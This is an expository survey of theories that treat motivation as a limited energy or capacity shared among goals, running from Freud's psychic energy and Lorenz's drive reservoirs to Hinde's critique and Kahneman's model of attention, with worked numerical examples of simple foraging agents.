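# Motivation as energy allocation: agents that divide a limited resource among their goals

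## What it means to allocate motivation, and how that differs from maximising utility

In psychology and the study of animal behaviour, theories of motivation try to explain why a creature does one thing rather than another, and why it keeps doing it. One family of theories proposes that the creature has a limited internal quantity, variously called energy, activation, effort or capacity. This quantity is divided among the creature's goals, and a goal's share determines how much attention and action it gets. Psychoanalysts and early ethologists (biologists who studied instinctive behaviour) held versions of this idea. Psychologists later applied it to attention, and others built it into simulated animals and artificial agents. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics and philosophy, has no such quantity.

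The usual test case is an agent that needs food and water and can do only one thing at a time. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) traces this case back to Aristotle, who wondered whether an equally hungry and thirsty person would stay stuck midway between food and drink. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the puzzle became known as Buridan's ass. Real animals rarely get stuck like this, but they do have to choose what to do next. Tyrrell (1993) opens a thesis on the subject with a zebra that is short of food and water while a predator lurks nearby, so it has reason to graze, to walk to the water hole and to stand still. Researchers call this problem action selection, which means choosing one action at each moment when several needs compete.

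### Maximising expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser solves the zebra's problem on a single scale. It has a utility for every outcome, a number that measures how much it prefers that outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each act. It weights the utilities by the probabilities, adds them up, and picks the act with the highest total. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*:

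EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here the sum runs over all outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but leaves the umbrella, because leaving it now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4. The choice therefore depends on the relative distances between the utilities as well as their order, but multiplying every utility by ten or adding a hundred to each doesn't change it.

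A utility maximiser does not divide a limited resource among its goals. When it is thirsty, it assigns a low utility to staying thirsty without lowering the value of food. Food affects its choice only through the outcomes that include it.

Philosophers disagree about what U measures, and this affects how deep the contrast with energy models goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), separates psychological realists, who take utility to be a real quantity such as strength of desire, from formalists, who take it to be a convenient way of representing preferences. On the formalist view, a creature that runs entirely on internal reservoirs still counts as a maximiser if its choices are consistent enough. (Some theorists also argue that inconsistent choosers do worse by their own standards.) The contrast that follows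 is therefore mainly between mechanisms, and whether they also produce different behaviour depends on the details.

### Dividing a budget

The alternative starts from a motivational resource, the limited quantity that the goals share. The agent has a budget E, the total of the resource available at one time. Each of its n goals receives a share, and the shares cannot add up to more than the budget:

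e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ ≤ E, with no share below zero

An allocation rule sets each goal's share of the budget. Its inputs are usually drives, which are internal variables that grow with a need and push the agent towards behaviour that meets it. Sometimes the rule also uses the shares from the moment before. A mapping then turns the shares into attention (the use of limited processing on some signals at the expense of others) and into action. The mapping can be proportional, so that a goal with 60% of the budget gets 60% of the processing, or a 60% chance of controlling the next move. It can also be winner-take-all, so that the goal with the largest share gets everything.

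Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, built an agent that fits this scheme closely. It moves around a small grid and monitors hunger, thirst, suffocation and a dummy signal with no information about any need. Each signal's share is the probability that the agent reads it correctly, and the four shares can total at most 2.60. An even split gives each signal 0.65. Under the allocation rule, the agent estimates at every step how depleted each need is and gives the signal for the most depleted one 0.90, which leaves about 0.567 for each of the other three signals.

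A maximiser can also face scarcity. It treats the scarce resource as one more fact about its situation and looks for the most valuable use of it. In the textbook case, it divides the resource until one more unit would do equal good everywhere. In an allocating agent, each goal's share of the resource is its priority in the competition with the other goals, and that priority need not rest on any further scale of value. Many designs mix the two approaches. Grimbly and colleagues' agent has a budget for perception, but it then chooses among plans by a score that rewards, among other things, reaching the bodily states it prefers.

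### What "energy" refers to

Metabolic energy, the glucose and other fuel that cells burn, is the only quantity in this literature that is energy in the physicist's sense. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* treats it as what hard thinking uses up, but also lists rival accounts, including two that don't require a fuel. In one, the thinker gives up mental leisure, and in the other, the value of the tasks they could have been doing instead.

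Effort is harder to define. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, find no agreed definition. Some researchers mean a force exerted against a resistance, some the use of a resource, and some whatever comes between a person's capacity and the resulting performance. Among those who speak of resources, some mean glucose and others a limited capacity for processing. *Cognitive Reserve?* describes a proposal by Shenhav that the limit is purely structural, with the brain restricting how many processes run at once because they share pathways and would interfere with one another. Bruya and Tang (2018), in *Is Attention Really Effort?*, point out that Daniel Kahneman criticised other theories early in *Attention and Effort* (1973) for leaving out energy, but then almost always wrote "effort" rather than "energy".

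Activation is a number attached to a node, a memory or a behaviour, and it sets how likely the agent is to use that item. A program can raise or lower it without using up any resource. Precision, the quantity in Grimbly and colleagues' forager, is the weight an agent gives a signal when it updates its beliefs. It is more like a measure of sharpness than a supply that runs down with use.

In some designs, parts of the agent transfer an internal currency to one another, and a part that gives some away has less left. In others, "common currency" only means a common scale. *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics* (Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in the second sense. It converts hunger, body temperature and other needs into drives on comparable scales, so that the agent can weigh them against one another without transferring anything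 between them. The paper also describes an "energy landscape", a surface with a valley for each motivation, on which the agent's motivational state moves like a particle. This energy is a mathematical concept borrowed from physics, and the movement doesn't use up any resource.

Most models, then, use the word "energy" by analogy, which can lead readers to expect them to behave like physical systems. Physical energy is conserved, and an engine stops when it runs out of fuel. A motivational model has these properties only if its designer put them in.

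### Stock, flow and conservation

A stock is a quantity that runs down as the agent spends it and must then be refilled. *Deriving Mental Energy From Task Completion* describes mental energy as a stock: people start from a baseline level, spend some of it on a task, run a deficit and then replenish it. A flow is a fixed capacity that is available afresh at each moment, so the agent can neither exhaust it nor save it for later. Kahneman's attention is a flow, since the limit applies to how much a person can deploy at any one time. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* compares effort to the fuel that a car's engine burns to hold a given speed, with the width of the fuel line limiting how fast fuel can reach the engine. Like the car, an agent may have both kinds of limit at once.

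Conservation means that what one goal gains, others must lose. In Grimbly and colleagues' forager, raising the neediest signal from 0.65 to 0.90 lowers each of the others by about 0.08. This constrains the agent only while the budget is tight. With a budget of 4, the agent could read all four signals perfectly and would have nothing to trade off. Conservation across goals also doesn't guarantee that the stock will last, since it can hold at every moment while the stock shrinks over the day.

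Drives can be independent instead. Konrad Lorenz's classic model of instinct, as Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues summarise it, has separate reservoirs, each filling with "energy" for one kind of behaviour until a valve opens. Filling the reservoir for fighting does not change the level of the one for feeding. The behaviours still compete for the body, which can carry out only one of them at a time, but this competition does not by itself imply a shared energy budget.

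Some cases fall in between. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) models an animal in which the motivations to eat and to drink suppress each other. The sum of the two motivations is not fixed, although a rise in one lowers the other, as it would if they shared a constant total.

Models of this kind differ in what quantity the agent divides, whether the total stays the same when the shares change, what a share does, and how the agent gets more. The foraging agent divides precision, and the total stays the same while the budget is tight. A larger share gives the agent a more reliable reading of one need, which also feeds into planning. The agent gets a fresh supply of precision at every step.

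### Food and water over five steps

Suppose an agent starts with a hunger of 6 and a thirst of 5. Each meal lowers hunger by 2, each drink lowers thirst by 2, and neither increases on its own.

The first version of the agent always serves the goal with the larger deficit. In budget terms, it receives one unit per step and gives all of it to that goal. The other version starts with five units to last five steps, and each step of activity uses one unit. It first divides the units in proportion to the two deficits, which after rounding gives 3 to food and 2 to water. It then works on one goal until that goal's share runs out.

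| Step | Larger-deficit agent | Hunger, thirst | Stock agent | Hunger, thirst | Units left (food, water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6, 5 | | 6, 5 | 3, 2 |
| 1 | eats | 4, 5 | eats | 4, 5 | 2, 2 |
| 2 | drinks | 4, 3 | eats | 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | eats | 2, 3 | eats | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| 4 | drinks | 2, 1 | drinks | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| 5 | eats | 0, 1 | drinks | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The larger-deficit agent switches four times and the stock agent once. The stock agent stays with its meal because its rule is to finish one share before starting the next. Carrying the stock over is not enough on its own, because an agent that did so but served whichever goal had more units left at the moment would soon alternate too.

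Both agents end in the same state, so they can differ only in the path they take or the penalty for switching. Marshall and colleagues score an animal by adding the squares of its deficits, which makes one large deficit worse than two medium ones. The alternating agent is ahead midway through the run (13 against 25 after step 3, where lower is better), so an interruption then would favour it. This fits a known result, which Marshall and colleagues cite, that always serving the highest motivation is optimal if switching carries no penalty.

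Now suppose the food and the water are apart, so that each switch takes one step of walking, and the agent starts at the food. The larger-deficit agent eats, walks, drinks, walks and eats, finishing at hunger 2 and thirst 3, a score of 13. The stock agent eats three times, uses one step from water's share to walk, and drinks once. It finishes at hunger 0 and thirst 3, a score of 9.

A maximiser that maximised only the final score, and knew that it had five steps, would outscore both agents. It would eat twice, walk, and drink twice, for a score of 5. An allocating agent could do the same if its rule had given 2 units to food and 3 to water. The stock agent's shortfall therefore comes from its crude allocation rule, which ignored the walk, and not from having shares. The maximiser had to know the distance and the length of the run, and had to compare whole sequences of actions. If something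 salty in the first meal unexpectedly raised thirst by 4, the larger-deficit agent would set off for the water at once, while the stock agent would eat two more meals first.

The alternating pattern is familiar to designers of artificial agents. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022) calls it "motive fluttering". Its agents pursue whichever motive is strongest, and because the strengths constantly change, an agent may cycle from one motive to the next. Marshall and colleagues tested mutual suppression between motivations as a remedy, using a simulated animal whose motivations did not draw on a shared stock. They varied both the walking time and the chance of interruption over an order of magnitude. The best-scoring versions of the animal always had motivations that suppressed each other, because suppression increased the difference in strength between the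 two and made switches rarer. The gain was moderate, with an average gap of a little over 12% between the best and worst settings.

Richman and colleagues found similar persistence in mice. They gave hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of free choices between equally accessible spouts of liquid food and water. The mice chose in long bouts with sudden switches, rather than alternating regularly once their needs were level. When the two needs were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. That choice predicted the next one better than the size of the needs did. The bout lengths are evidence against a simple version of the stock agent, even though the persistence seems to fit it. If each reward drew down a share, a switch should become more likely as the bout went on. The bout lengths instead followed the pattern expected when the chance of switching hardly depends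 on how long the bout has lasted. Richman and colleagues model the choice as a state that drifts at random across a landscape with valleys, much as Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues had done.

### Attention and action can receive different shares

So far, each goal's share has given it a turn at action. An agent can also divide its attention among its goals, and the two allocations need not match. At step 3 in the table, the stock agent is eating, so all of its action goes to food, but its hunger is nearly gone and its thirst is 5. It would do well to monitor its thirst more closely than its hunger.

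Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, varied attention and action separately. Their agent needs food, water and oxygen, and dies if any of them runs out. To shift its attention, it divides a fixed total precision of 1.95, giving 0.9 to the need it believes is most urgent and 0.525 to each of the others. To shift its action, it raises its preference for food or water according to how large it believes each deficit is. More attention to one need therefore leaves less for the others, but in these runs a stronger preference for water did not change the preference for food. A single agent can thus divide a fixed budget of attention among its needs while its preferences vary independently.

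With even attention and fixed preferences, the agent survived on average for 56% of an episode. Shifting attention alone raised that to 83%. Shifting preferences alone raised it to 67%, though that gain was uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Shifting both raised it to 94%. On 72 other grid layouts, each change helped on average, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

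The difference between allocating motivation and maximising utility is clearest with oxygen. The agent loses oxygen in the water and recovers it on land without doing anything, so it has no oxygen tile to walk to and no preference to raise. It can give oxygen the largest share of its attention, but it can act on that only by getting out of the water or staying out.

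## Psychic energy and reservoirs of drive, 1895 to 1960

Psychologists took the word "energy" from nineteenth-century physics. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, began studying medicine in Vienna in 1873 and later joined the laboratory of Ernst Brücke. Brücke belonged to a circle of physiologists who had vowed to explain living things by physical and chemical forces alone. *The Epistemological Foundations of Freud's Energetics Model* (2018) traces Freud's idea of psychic energy to this circle, and especially to Hermann von Helmholtz, an early theorist of the conservation of energy.

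In *The Defense Neuro-Psychoses* (1894), Freud treats the strength of an idea as an amount that a person can move elsewhere. He argues that patients who cannot bear an idea can't erase the memory, but can weaken the idea by diverting the excitation attached to it. In a passage reproduced by EPhEP, a French school of psychopathology, he gives this excitation all the characteristics of a quantity, though he admits that nobody has a way to measure it. It can grow, shrink, move and discharge, and it spreads over memories rather like an electric charge.

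### Quantity in the neurones

A year later Freud tried to locate this quantity in the nervous system. His *Project for a Scientific Psychology*, a manuscript he started in 1895 and never completed, describes the mind in terms of neurones and a quantity, Q, that flows between them. Freud requires Q to obey the general laws of motion but does not say what it is physically. A neurone that holds some Q is "cathected", and "cathexis" came to mean the investment of energy in an idea, a person or a thing as well as in a neurone.

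In Freud's model, neurones tend to get rid of Q. When Q comes from outside the body, a reflex is often enough, because pulling away from a painful stimulus both discharges the Q and ends the stimulus. But Q also comes from hunger, breathing and sexuality, which an animal cannot pull away from. Hunger ends only when the animal has eaten, and getting food generally takes more effort than the hunger itself supplies. The nervous system therefore has to keep a store of Q, which the body replenishes and action drains. Freud places this store in a group of permanently filled neurones that he calls the ego.

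Freud's allocation rule resembles the one for electric current. When Q reaches a neurone with several exits, it divides among them in inverse proportion to their resistance. If an exit's share is smaller than its resistance, practically nothing gets through. An exit's resistance drops temporarily when the neurone it leads to already holds Q, which is how the ego influences the flow.

Freud gives no numbers, but suppose that five units of Q reach neurone a, which holds a painful memory. Neurone a has two exits, one to neurone b, which sets off distress, and one to a neurone in the ego. Each exit has a resistance of 2, so 2.5 units go each way and the distress begins. Now suppose that the ego fills its own neurone beforehand, which cuts the resistance on that side to 0.5. Then 1 unit goes towards b and 4 go towards the ego. One unit is too little to pass a resistance of 2, so the distress never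 starts.

Attention works in a similar way. The ego sends Q to the neurones that carry a perception, adding to the Q that came in through the senses. The extra Q lets the current reach more distant memories, and the person can ask what the thing they have just seen means. Without it, the incoming Q splits repeatedly until it is too small to flow further, which Freud thought must happen to countless perceptions every day.

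In Freud's model, whatever Q one exit gains at a junction the others lose, but the total amount of Q is not fixed. A painful memory can trigger the release of more Q inside the body, and the ego can offset this only up to a limit. Beyond that limit, Freud thought, a person can no longer reflect and acts in haste. Helmholtz's principle of energy conservation applies to isolated systems, and the nervous system is not isolated because the body keeps supplying it with Q.

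Freud soon lost faith in the manuscript. In late November 1895 he wrote that he no longer understood the state of mind in which he had "concocted" it, and twenty years later he judged that every attempt to picture excitation travelling along nerve fibres had failed. He continued to explain the mind in terms of amounts of energy and how they were distributed, but he no longer tied that energy to neurones.

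### Libido as a shared budget

Freud's later writings apply the idea to libido, his term for sexual energy in a broad sense that includes love. Freud (1914), in *On Narcissism*, divides it between the self and other people or things: "The more of the one is employed, the more the other becomes depleted." He compares the self to the body of an amoeba, which puts out extensions and can draw them back in. Someone in love has invested nearly all their libido in the loved person. Freud sees the opposite extreme in some patients with schizophrenia, who lose interest in the world and develop grand ideas about themselves. In his account, the libido they withdrew from the world has gone to the self.

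Grief is the case most like a budget running short. In *Mourning and Melancholia*, Freud (1917) argues that mourners lose interest in everything that does not recall the dead person because mourning "leaves nothing over" for other purposes. The libido is still tied to the dead person through many separate memories and expectations. The mourner has to bring up each one, invest libido heavily in it for a while and then detach from it, which takes time and energy. When this work is finished, the mourner can take an interest in other things again.

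This account explains why grief should crowd out unrelated interests and why it should take so long, but it is hard to test. A person who found the world less worth engaging with after a death would behave much the same, and an expected-utility theorist could describe that person by lowering the utilities of many outcomes at once. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would need to measure the energy separately from the loss of interest it is supposed to explain. Freud had no such measure, and he warned that his material on melancholia came from a small number of cases.

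Freud's libido budget also covers only some motives. In 1914 he kept libido apart from the energy of the "ego-instincts", which serve self-preservation, and likened the distinction to the popular one between hunger and love. On this theory, love for one person competes with love for another and with self-love, but hunger draws on a separate supply. He conceded that both energies might have started out as one, but thought it pointless to argue about it. He also changed his account of where libido is stored. *Ego-libido/object-libido*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes him in 1915 calling the ego the "great reservoir" that sends libido out and takes it back, and in 1923 giving that role to the id, the part of the mind he associated with the instincts.

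### Lorenz's tank

Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian zoologist and a founder of ethology, developed his own reservoir model from watching birds. Sometimes a bird makes the movements of catching an insect when there is no insect. Lorenz called this vacuum activity, a term that Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, dates to a 1932 paper. Many biologists then held that an instinct was a chain of reflexes, which a stimulus has to set off. Others explained instinctive behaviour by the goal it served. A bird snapping at empty air has neither the stimulus nor any prospect of reaching the goal. Lorenz used the example mainly against the goal-based explanation, and at first he still thought of instincts as reflexes. Later, as Vicedo (2009) recounts in *The Father of Ethology and the Foster Mother of Ducks*, he described them as internal sources of motivation.

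His model of 1950 is a piece of imaginary plumbing, and Tyrrell's thesis on action selection goes through it part by part. Water runs from a tap into a reservoir at a steady rate, representing the internal build-up of readiness for one kind of behaviour. An outlet at the bottom has a valve. The water presses on the valve from inside, and a weight on a scale pan pulls it open from outside. The weight stands for an external stimulus, such as the sight of a rival. Inhibition from higher centres in the brain works against both. When the valve opens, water runs into a trough with a row of holes. A stronger flow reaches more of the holes, which represents a more intense performance, such as a bolder attack. As Tyrrell writes it, the force on the valve is

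F = Sp + kR − S

Here Sp is the strength of the external stimulus, R is the amount of water in the reservoir, k converts that amount into pressure, and S is the inhibition. The stimulus and the pressure add together, so a full reservoir can make up for a weak stimulus, and a strong stimulus can make up for a nearly empty reservoir.

The following example uses a fighting fish that displays at rivals. The reservoir gains one unit at the start of every hour, k is 1, inhibition is 6, and a visible rival counts for 4. The valve opens when F is above zero, and the amount that flows out equals F. (Lorenz did not specify the quantities, so these are only one way of filling them in.)

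| Hour | Rival in view? | Reservoir | Force on the valve | Behaviour | Reservoir afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | 4 + 1 − 6 = −1 | none | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | no | 2, 3, 4 | −4, −3, −2 | none | 4 |
| 5 | yes | 5 | 4 + 5 − 6 = 3 | strong display | 2 |
| 6 | yes | 3 | 4 + 3 − 6 = 1 | weak display | 2 |
| 7 to 10 | no | 3, 4, 5, 6 | −3, −2, −1, 0 | none | 6 |
| 11 | no | 7 | 0 + 7 − 6 = 1 | weak display at nothing | 6 |

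The same rival has no effect in hour 1 and sets off a strong display in hour 5. By hour 11 the fish displays with no rival present. This is vacuum activity, which occurs in the model because water flows in steadily and only performing the behavior lets it out. Tyrrell mentions real examples that Lorenz had in mind. Fighting fish without rivals eventually display at unsuitable objects or at nothing, and cats with nothing to hunt stalk prey that isn't there.

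Adding a reservoir for feeding would change nothing in the table, because Lorenz gave every fixed action pattern (an inborn, stereotyped movement) its own independent energy system, as Vicedo notes. The main difference from Freud's libido is that these amounts of energy can all rise together, whereas in *On Narcissism* more libido for one object means less for another. Lorenz's model gives a strength for each kind of behaviour but has no allocation rule for an animal with two open valves, so Tyrrell had to add one when he tested the model by computer.

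### Energy that flows down a hierarchy, and drive that multiplies

Niko Tinbergen, the Dutch zoologist who developed ethology with Lorenz, proposed a model in which activities share energy to some extent. He placed the centres that control behaviour in a hierarchy, with a major instinct such as reproduction at the top, narrower activities such as fighting and nesting beneath it, and particular movements lower still. Hormones and other internal influences supply energy to the top centre. A block keeps the energy there until the right external stimulus removes the block. For a male stickleback in spring, the sight of another male entering his territory unblocks the centre for fighting, and energy can then pass from that centre to the centres for particular ways of fighting.

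In Tyrrell's reading of Tinbergen's hierarchy, each centre releases energy that flows down to the centres below, which share it. Performing the final act, such as mating or eating, drains that part of the hierarchy, including the energy that drove the search for a mate or food. So the centres within one major instinct share a supply, while feeding and reproduction each have their own source at the top.

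How the lower centres divide the supply is unclear. Tinbergen wrote that strong activation of one pattern usually prevents another from functioning, which suggests a winner-take-all rule more than proportional shares. Lower centres can also receive some energy directly from internal and external stimuli, so their total may differ from the amount supplied by higher centres. Tinbergen offered the scheme as a working hypothesis, and Tyrrell found it too ambiguous to program as it stood.

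Clark Hull, an American psychologist who studied learning in rats, used drive in another way. In Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943), an animal's tendency to make a response is the product of its habit strength, which grows with rewarded practice, and its drive, which grows with need:

tendency = habit strength × drive

Suppose a rat has a habit strength of 0.6 for pressing a lever and 0.3 for pulling a chain. With a drive of 10, its tendencies to press and pull are 6 and 3. If the rat goes longer without food and its drive rises to 20, they become 12 and 6. With no drive, both are zero, however well the rat has learned. Because Hull multiplied drive by habit strength, a rise in drive adds more to strong habits than to weak ones. In Lorenz's sum, an extra unit in the reservoir adds the same force whatever the stimulus.

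Hull pooled the animal's various needs into one general drive, but the responses do not divide that drive between them. The full drive amplifies every response tendency, so training the rat to pull the chain more reliably does not weaken its tendency to press the lever. Tyrrell restates Hull's equation with a separate product for each need and gives control to the need with the highest value. The needs then compete for control of the animal's body, but not for energy.

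### Hinde's critique

Robert Hinde, a British zoologist, attacked the energy models in a series of papers, the best known from 1959 and 1960. Beer's review *Ethology* (1964) sets out the case against these models in detail. One objection was physiological. Lorenz and Tinbergen wrote of impulses damming up, sparking over and discharging, but nothing known about nerve cells suggested that impulses could do this.

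Hinde's behavioural evidence is a stronger objection, because it applies even if the reservoir is only a metaphor. If one level of energy lies behind a kind of behaviour, all the signs of a high level should appear together. The animal should respond sooner, more often, more intensely, for longer and to weaker stimuli. Hinde found that such measures often agreed poorly. Beer found the same in his gulls, where one measure of the tendency to incubate could contradict another. A single number for each kind of behaviour can't reproduce this, whether it represents the level in a reservoir or a share of a budget.

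Hinde also studied how chaffinches mob a predator, and how their response wanes when the stimulus is repeated. He needed several processes to explain what he saw. Some effects wore off in seconds, some in minutes, and others took weeks. Each range could include effects that strengthened the response as well as effects that weakened it, and some applied only to the particular stimulus the bird had met. A reservoir that drains and refills at fixed rates would produce a decline followed by a steady recovery, and it could not explain why some effects were specific to one stimulus.

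Hinde also objected that Lorenz used energy to explain too much. In Lorenz's account, energy powers the behaviour, determines which behaviour appears, directs it, keeps it going and ends it. Hinde saw good reason to think that these depend on different causes, and giving them all one name discourages researchers from looking for the causes separately. Lorenz's distinction between stimuli that fill the reservoir and stimuli that open the valve had the opposite fault. Many stimuli do both, and Hinde saw no good reason to assume two separate mechanisms inside the animal.

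### Behaviour that stops when a stimulus arrives

Lorenz held that a behaviour ends because performing it releases the energy behind it. In the early 1950s several ethologists, including Moynihan, Kortlandt and Hinde, showed that many sequences of behaviour end differently. According to Beer's summary of their work, these sequences end when a situation gives the animal a particular pattern of stimulation, and the animal need not spend any muscular energy at that point.

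Suppose an experimenter puts food directly into a hungry animal's stomach. In Lorenz's model, only the act of eating drains the reservoir for eating, so the animal should be as ready to eat as before. If signals of fullness end a meal, the animal should lose interest in food without taking a bite. The two accounts usually make the same prediction because eating and fullness ordinarily occur together, which may be why discharge seemed such a natural explanation.

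Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt supplied a mechanism for the stimulus account. When stripes move across a fly's field of view, the fly reflexively turns with them. The fly's own turns also sweep the stripes across its eyes, but do not trigger this reflex. Von Holst suspected that the nervous system compares the visual change it receives with the change the fly's own movement should produce, and corrects any difference. The usual explanation was that movement switches the reflex off. To test this, he and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and glued it in place, so that movement to the left looked like movement to the right. Whenever the fly moved, it spun in small circles until it was exhausted, because every correction made the mismatch larger. If movement switched off the reflex, rotating the head should have made no difference.

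The experiment shows how an animal can start and stop acting without a reservoir that fills and drains. Like a thermostat, the animal acts while its actual state differs from the state it expects, and stops when the two match. But a visual reflex in a fly is very different from hunger or aggression, and the experiment does not measure the energy behind either.

This removes the main reason for thinking of each drive as a stock. Drives could still compete for a limited flow, since an animal might regulate food and water by feedback but have too little attention for both. Hinde's objections do not address that possibility, and Lorenz's model, which gave each drive a separate tank, did not include it.

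### Was the energy ever meant literally?

Defenders could answer that the reservoir was only an analogy. Lorenz called it a thought model, and a conference of ethologists at Cambridge recommended as early as 1949 that researchers replace the older terms with "specific action potential". The new term meant only how likely an animal was to perform a given behaviour in a given situation, judged from past observation, and implied nothing about what was happening inside the animal.

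Beer doubts that the new term avoids the problem, and compares it to electrical resistance. If resistance is just the ratio of voltage to current, it describes a regularity without explaining it. An explanation has to add something, such as obstacles in the path of the electrons. Researchers who studied preening in terns defined the tendency to approach the nest by how likely the birds were to approach, then used this tendency to explain why they approached. Hinde had already warned in 1960 that a model can mislead by adding properties that the real thing lacks, or can stay so close to the observations that it explains nothing.

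Freud had defended libido in a similar way in 1914. He said that science rests on observation alone, and that notions like libido are the top of the structure and could be replaced without damaging the rest. He pointed out that physicists were still arguing about matter and attraction too. He also expected that special chemical substances would one day be found to underlie the psychic forces.

Some later psychoanalysts took him at his word and tried to do without psychic energy. Robert Holt, an American psychologist, argued in the 1960s and 1970s that psychic energy, libido and their conservation were the weakest part of a theory mainly about motivation, and that the evidence had made them untenable. In France, Jacques Lacan replaced the drives with "desire" and, as Denis recounts in *Psychic Energy*, mocked libido theory as an "astral myth".

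Freud's allocation rule fits the physiology especially poorly. He pictured a neurone as a passive vessel that fills from outside and empties into its neighbours, but neurones run on their own metabolic energy and pass on signals rather than energy. When a nerve impulse reaches a fork in the fibre, it can generally continue down both branches at full strength, so exciting one neighbour does not leave less for another. The splitting of a current described in the *Project* is therefore not what makes people's interests compete.

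One defence still treats psychic energy as a real quantity in the brain. *The Epistemological Foundations of Freud's Energetics Model* links Freud's principle that neurones get rid of excitation to the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which the brain minimises a quantity called free energy. Researchers can calculate free energy within a mathematical model, but it measures, roughly, how badly the brain's predictions fit the signals from its senses. Although Freud also thought that the nervous system keeps a quantity low, Friston's free energy is not a supply that a person could withdraw from one object and invest in another.

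## Attention as a limited capacity, 1970 to 1996

Around the time that ethologists gave up the idea of reservoirs of drive, experimental psychologists returned to the study of attention. For decades, behaviourists and Gestalt psychologists had tried to explain behaviour without it, and Kahneman (1973) notes in *Attention and Effort* that a major textbook of 1953 mentioned the word only once. By the end of the 1950s, attention was a central topic of the new cognitive psychology. Kahneman had met the idea of attention as a limited quantity in psychoanalysis, during a summer as research assistant to the psychologist David Rapaport, who introduced him to "the psychoanalytic view of attention as energy". Years later, when he thought of himself as a tough-minded experimenter, he was surprised by how much that summer had shaped his views.

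In Kahneman's theory, the limited resource is a general capacity for mental work, and any activity that needs attention draws on it. In earlier theories, the resource belonged to a drive such as hunger or libido.

### Kahneman's capacity model

Most theories of attention then assumed a bottleneck, a stage of processing that can handle only one thing at a time. Donald Broadbent placed it before perception, so a guest at a loud party perceives only one of the conversations reaching their ears. Deutsch and Deutsch placed it later, so the guest understands every conversation but can respond to only one. Kahneman thought the evidence contradicted both. Attending to one message changes what people perceive, but people can divide their attention, as drivers do when they talk to a passenger. Drivers tend to stop talking when they turn into traffic, which suggests that talking and driving compete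 for something.

A bottleneck model also leaves out how much attention a person has. A schoolboy who reads a detective story in class is attending to the wrong thing, while a drowsy one, Kahneman writes, has less attention to give.

In Kahneman's model, a mental activity needs both information specific to it, such as the sight of a word, and a general input that he calls effort, capacity or attention. The earliest stages of sensory analysis need only the information, but most later stages need both. Total capacity depends on arousal, the body's general level of activation, and is larger when arousal is moderately high than when it is low.

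An allocation policy divides this capacity among the possible activities. Lasting dispositions direct capacity towards new signals, sudden movements and the sound of one's own name. Momentary intentions direct it towards whatever the person is trying to do, such as listening to the voice in the right earphone. When two activities together demand more than the total, the policy tends to allocate enough to one of them for it to be completed. Very high arousal also changes the policy by concentrating attention on the main task.

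The total capacity available also responds to demand. Kahneman compares it to an electricity supply. When someone switches on a toaster, the generator burns more fuel to keep the voltage steady. The person only decides to make toast, and the toaster determines how much power it draws. Likewise, he argues, people choose what to do, and the task determines how much effort they exert. He suggests that readers multiply 83 by 27 in their heads, then imagine that their lives depend on remembering 7, 2, 5 and 9 for ten seconds. He thinks they couldn't work as hard at the second task as they had to at the first, even to save their lives.

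In 1968 Kahneman and two colleagues tested whether people make more mental effort when more money is at stake. They rewarded or fined people ten cents on some trials and two cents on others, and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. The larger stake had a marginal effect in an easy task and none in a harder one, while task difficulty had a clear effect. An expected-utility maximiser that could freely set its own effort would normally try harder for the larger stake. But the stakes were small, and Kahneman called the study far from conclusive.

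He also proposed that supply falls further behind demand as a task gets harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task demands 4 units of capacity and receives 3.9 of the 6 available, leaving 2.1 for monitoring the surroundings. When the task becomes harder and demands 8, arousal raises the total to 7, of which the task receives 6 and monitoring receives 1. The task gains 2.1 while monitoring loses only 1.1, because the total has grown. The total is therefore conserved only at a given level of arousal. This capacity is a flow, unlike the store of self-control that some later psychologists proposed.

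Unlike Freud, Kahneman had two possible ways to measure the limited resource in his theory. Pupil size changes with effort from second to second, and responses to an unexpected signal during a task show how much capacity is left, because people with little to spare respond slowly or miss the signal. Both measures are imperfect. Drugs and loud noises also raise arousal without any mental work, and Bruya and Tang object that Kahneman's book never clearly defines effort.

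### What an extra unit of resource buys

In 1975 Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow plotted performance on a task against the resources it receives. On their idealised curve, which Smith (2003) reproduces in *Course Handout*, performance starts to improve once resources pass a minimum, and later levels off. The task is resource-limited while more resources would improve performance. Once the curve levels off, the task is data-limited, because performance then depends on the quality of the signal or the memory. For example, listening harder doesn't help if a sound is too faint to make out.

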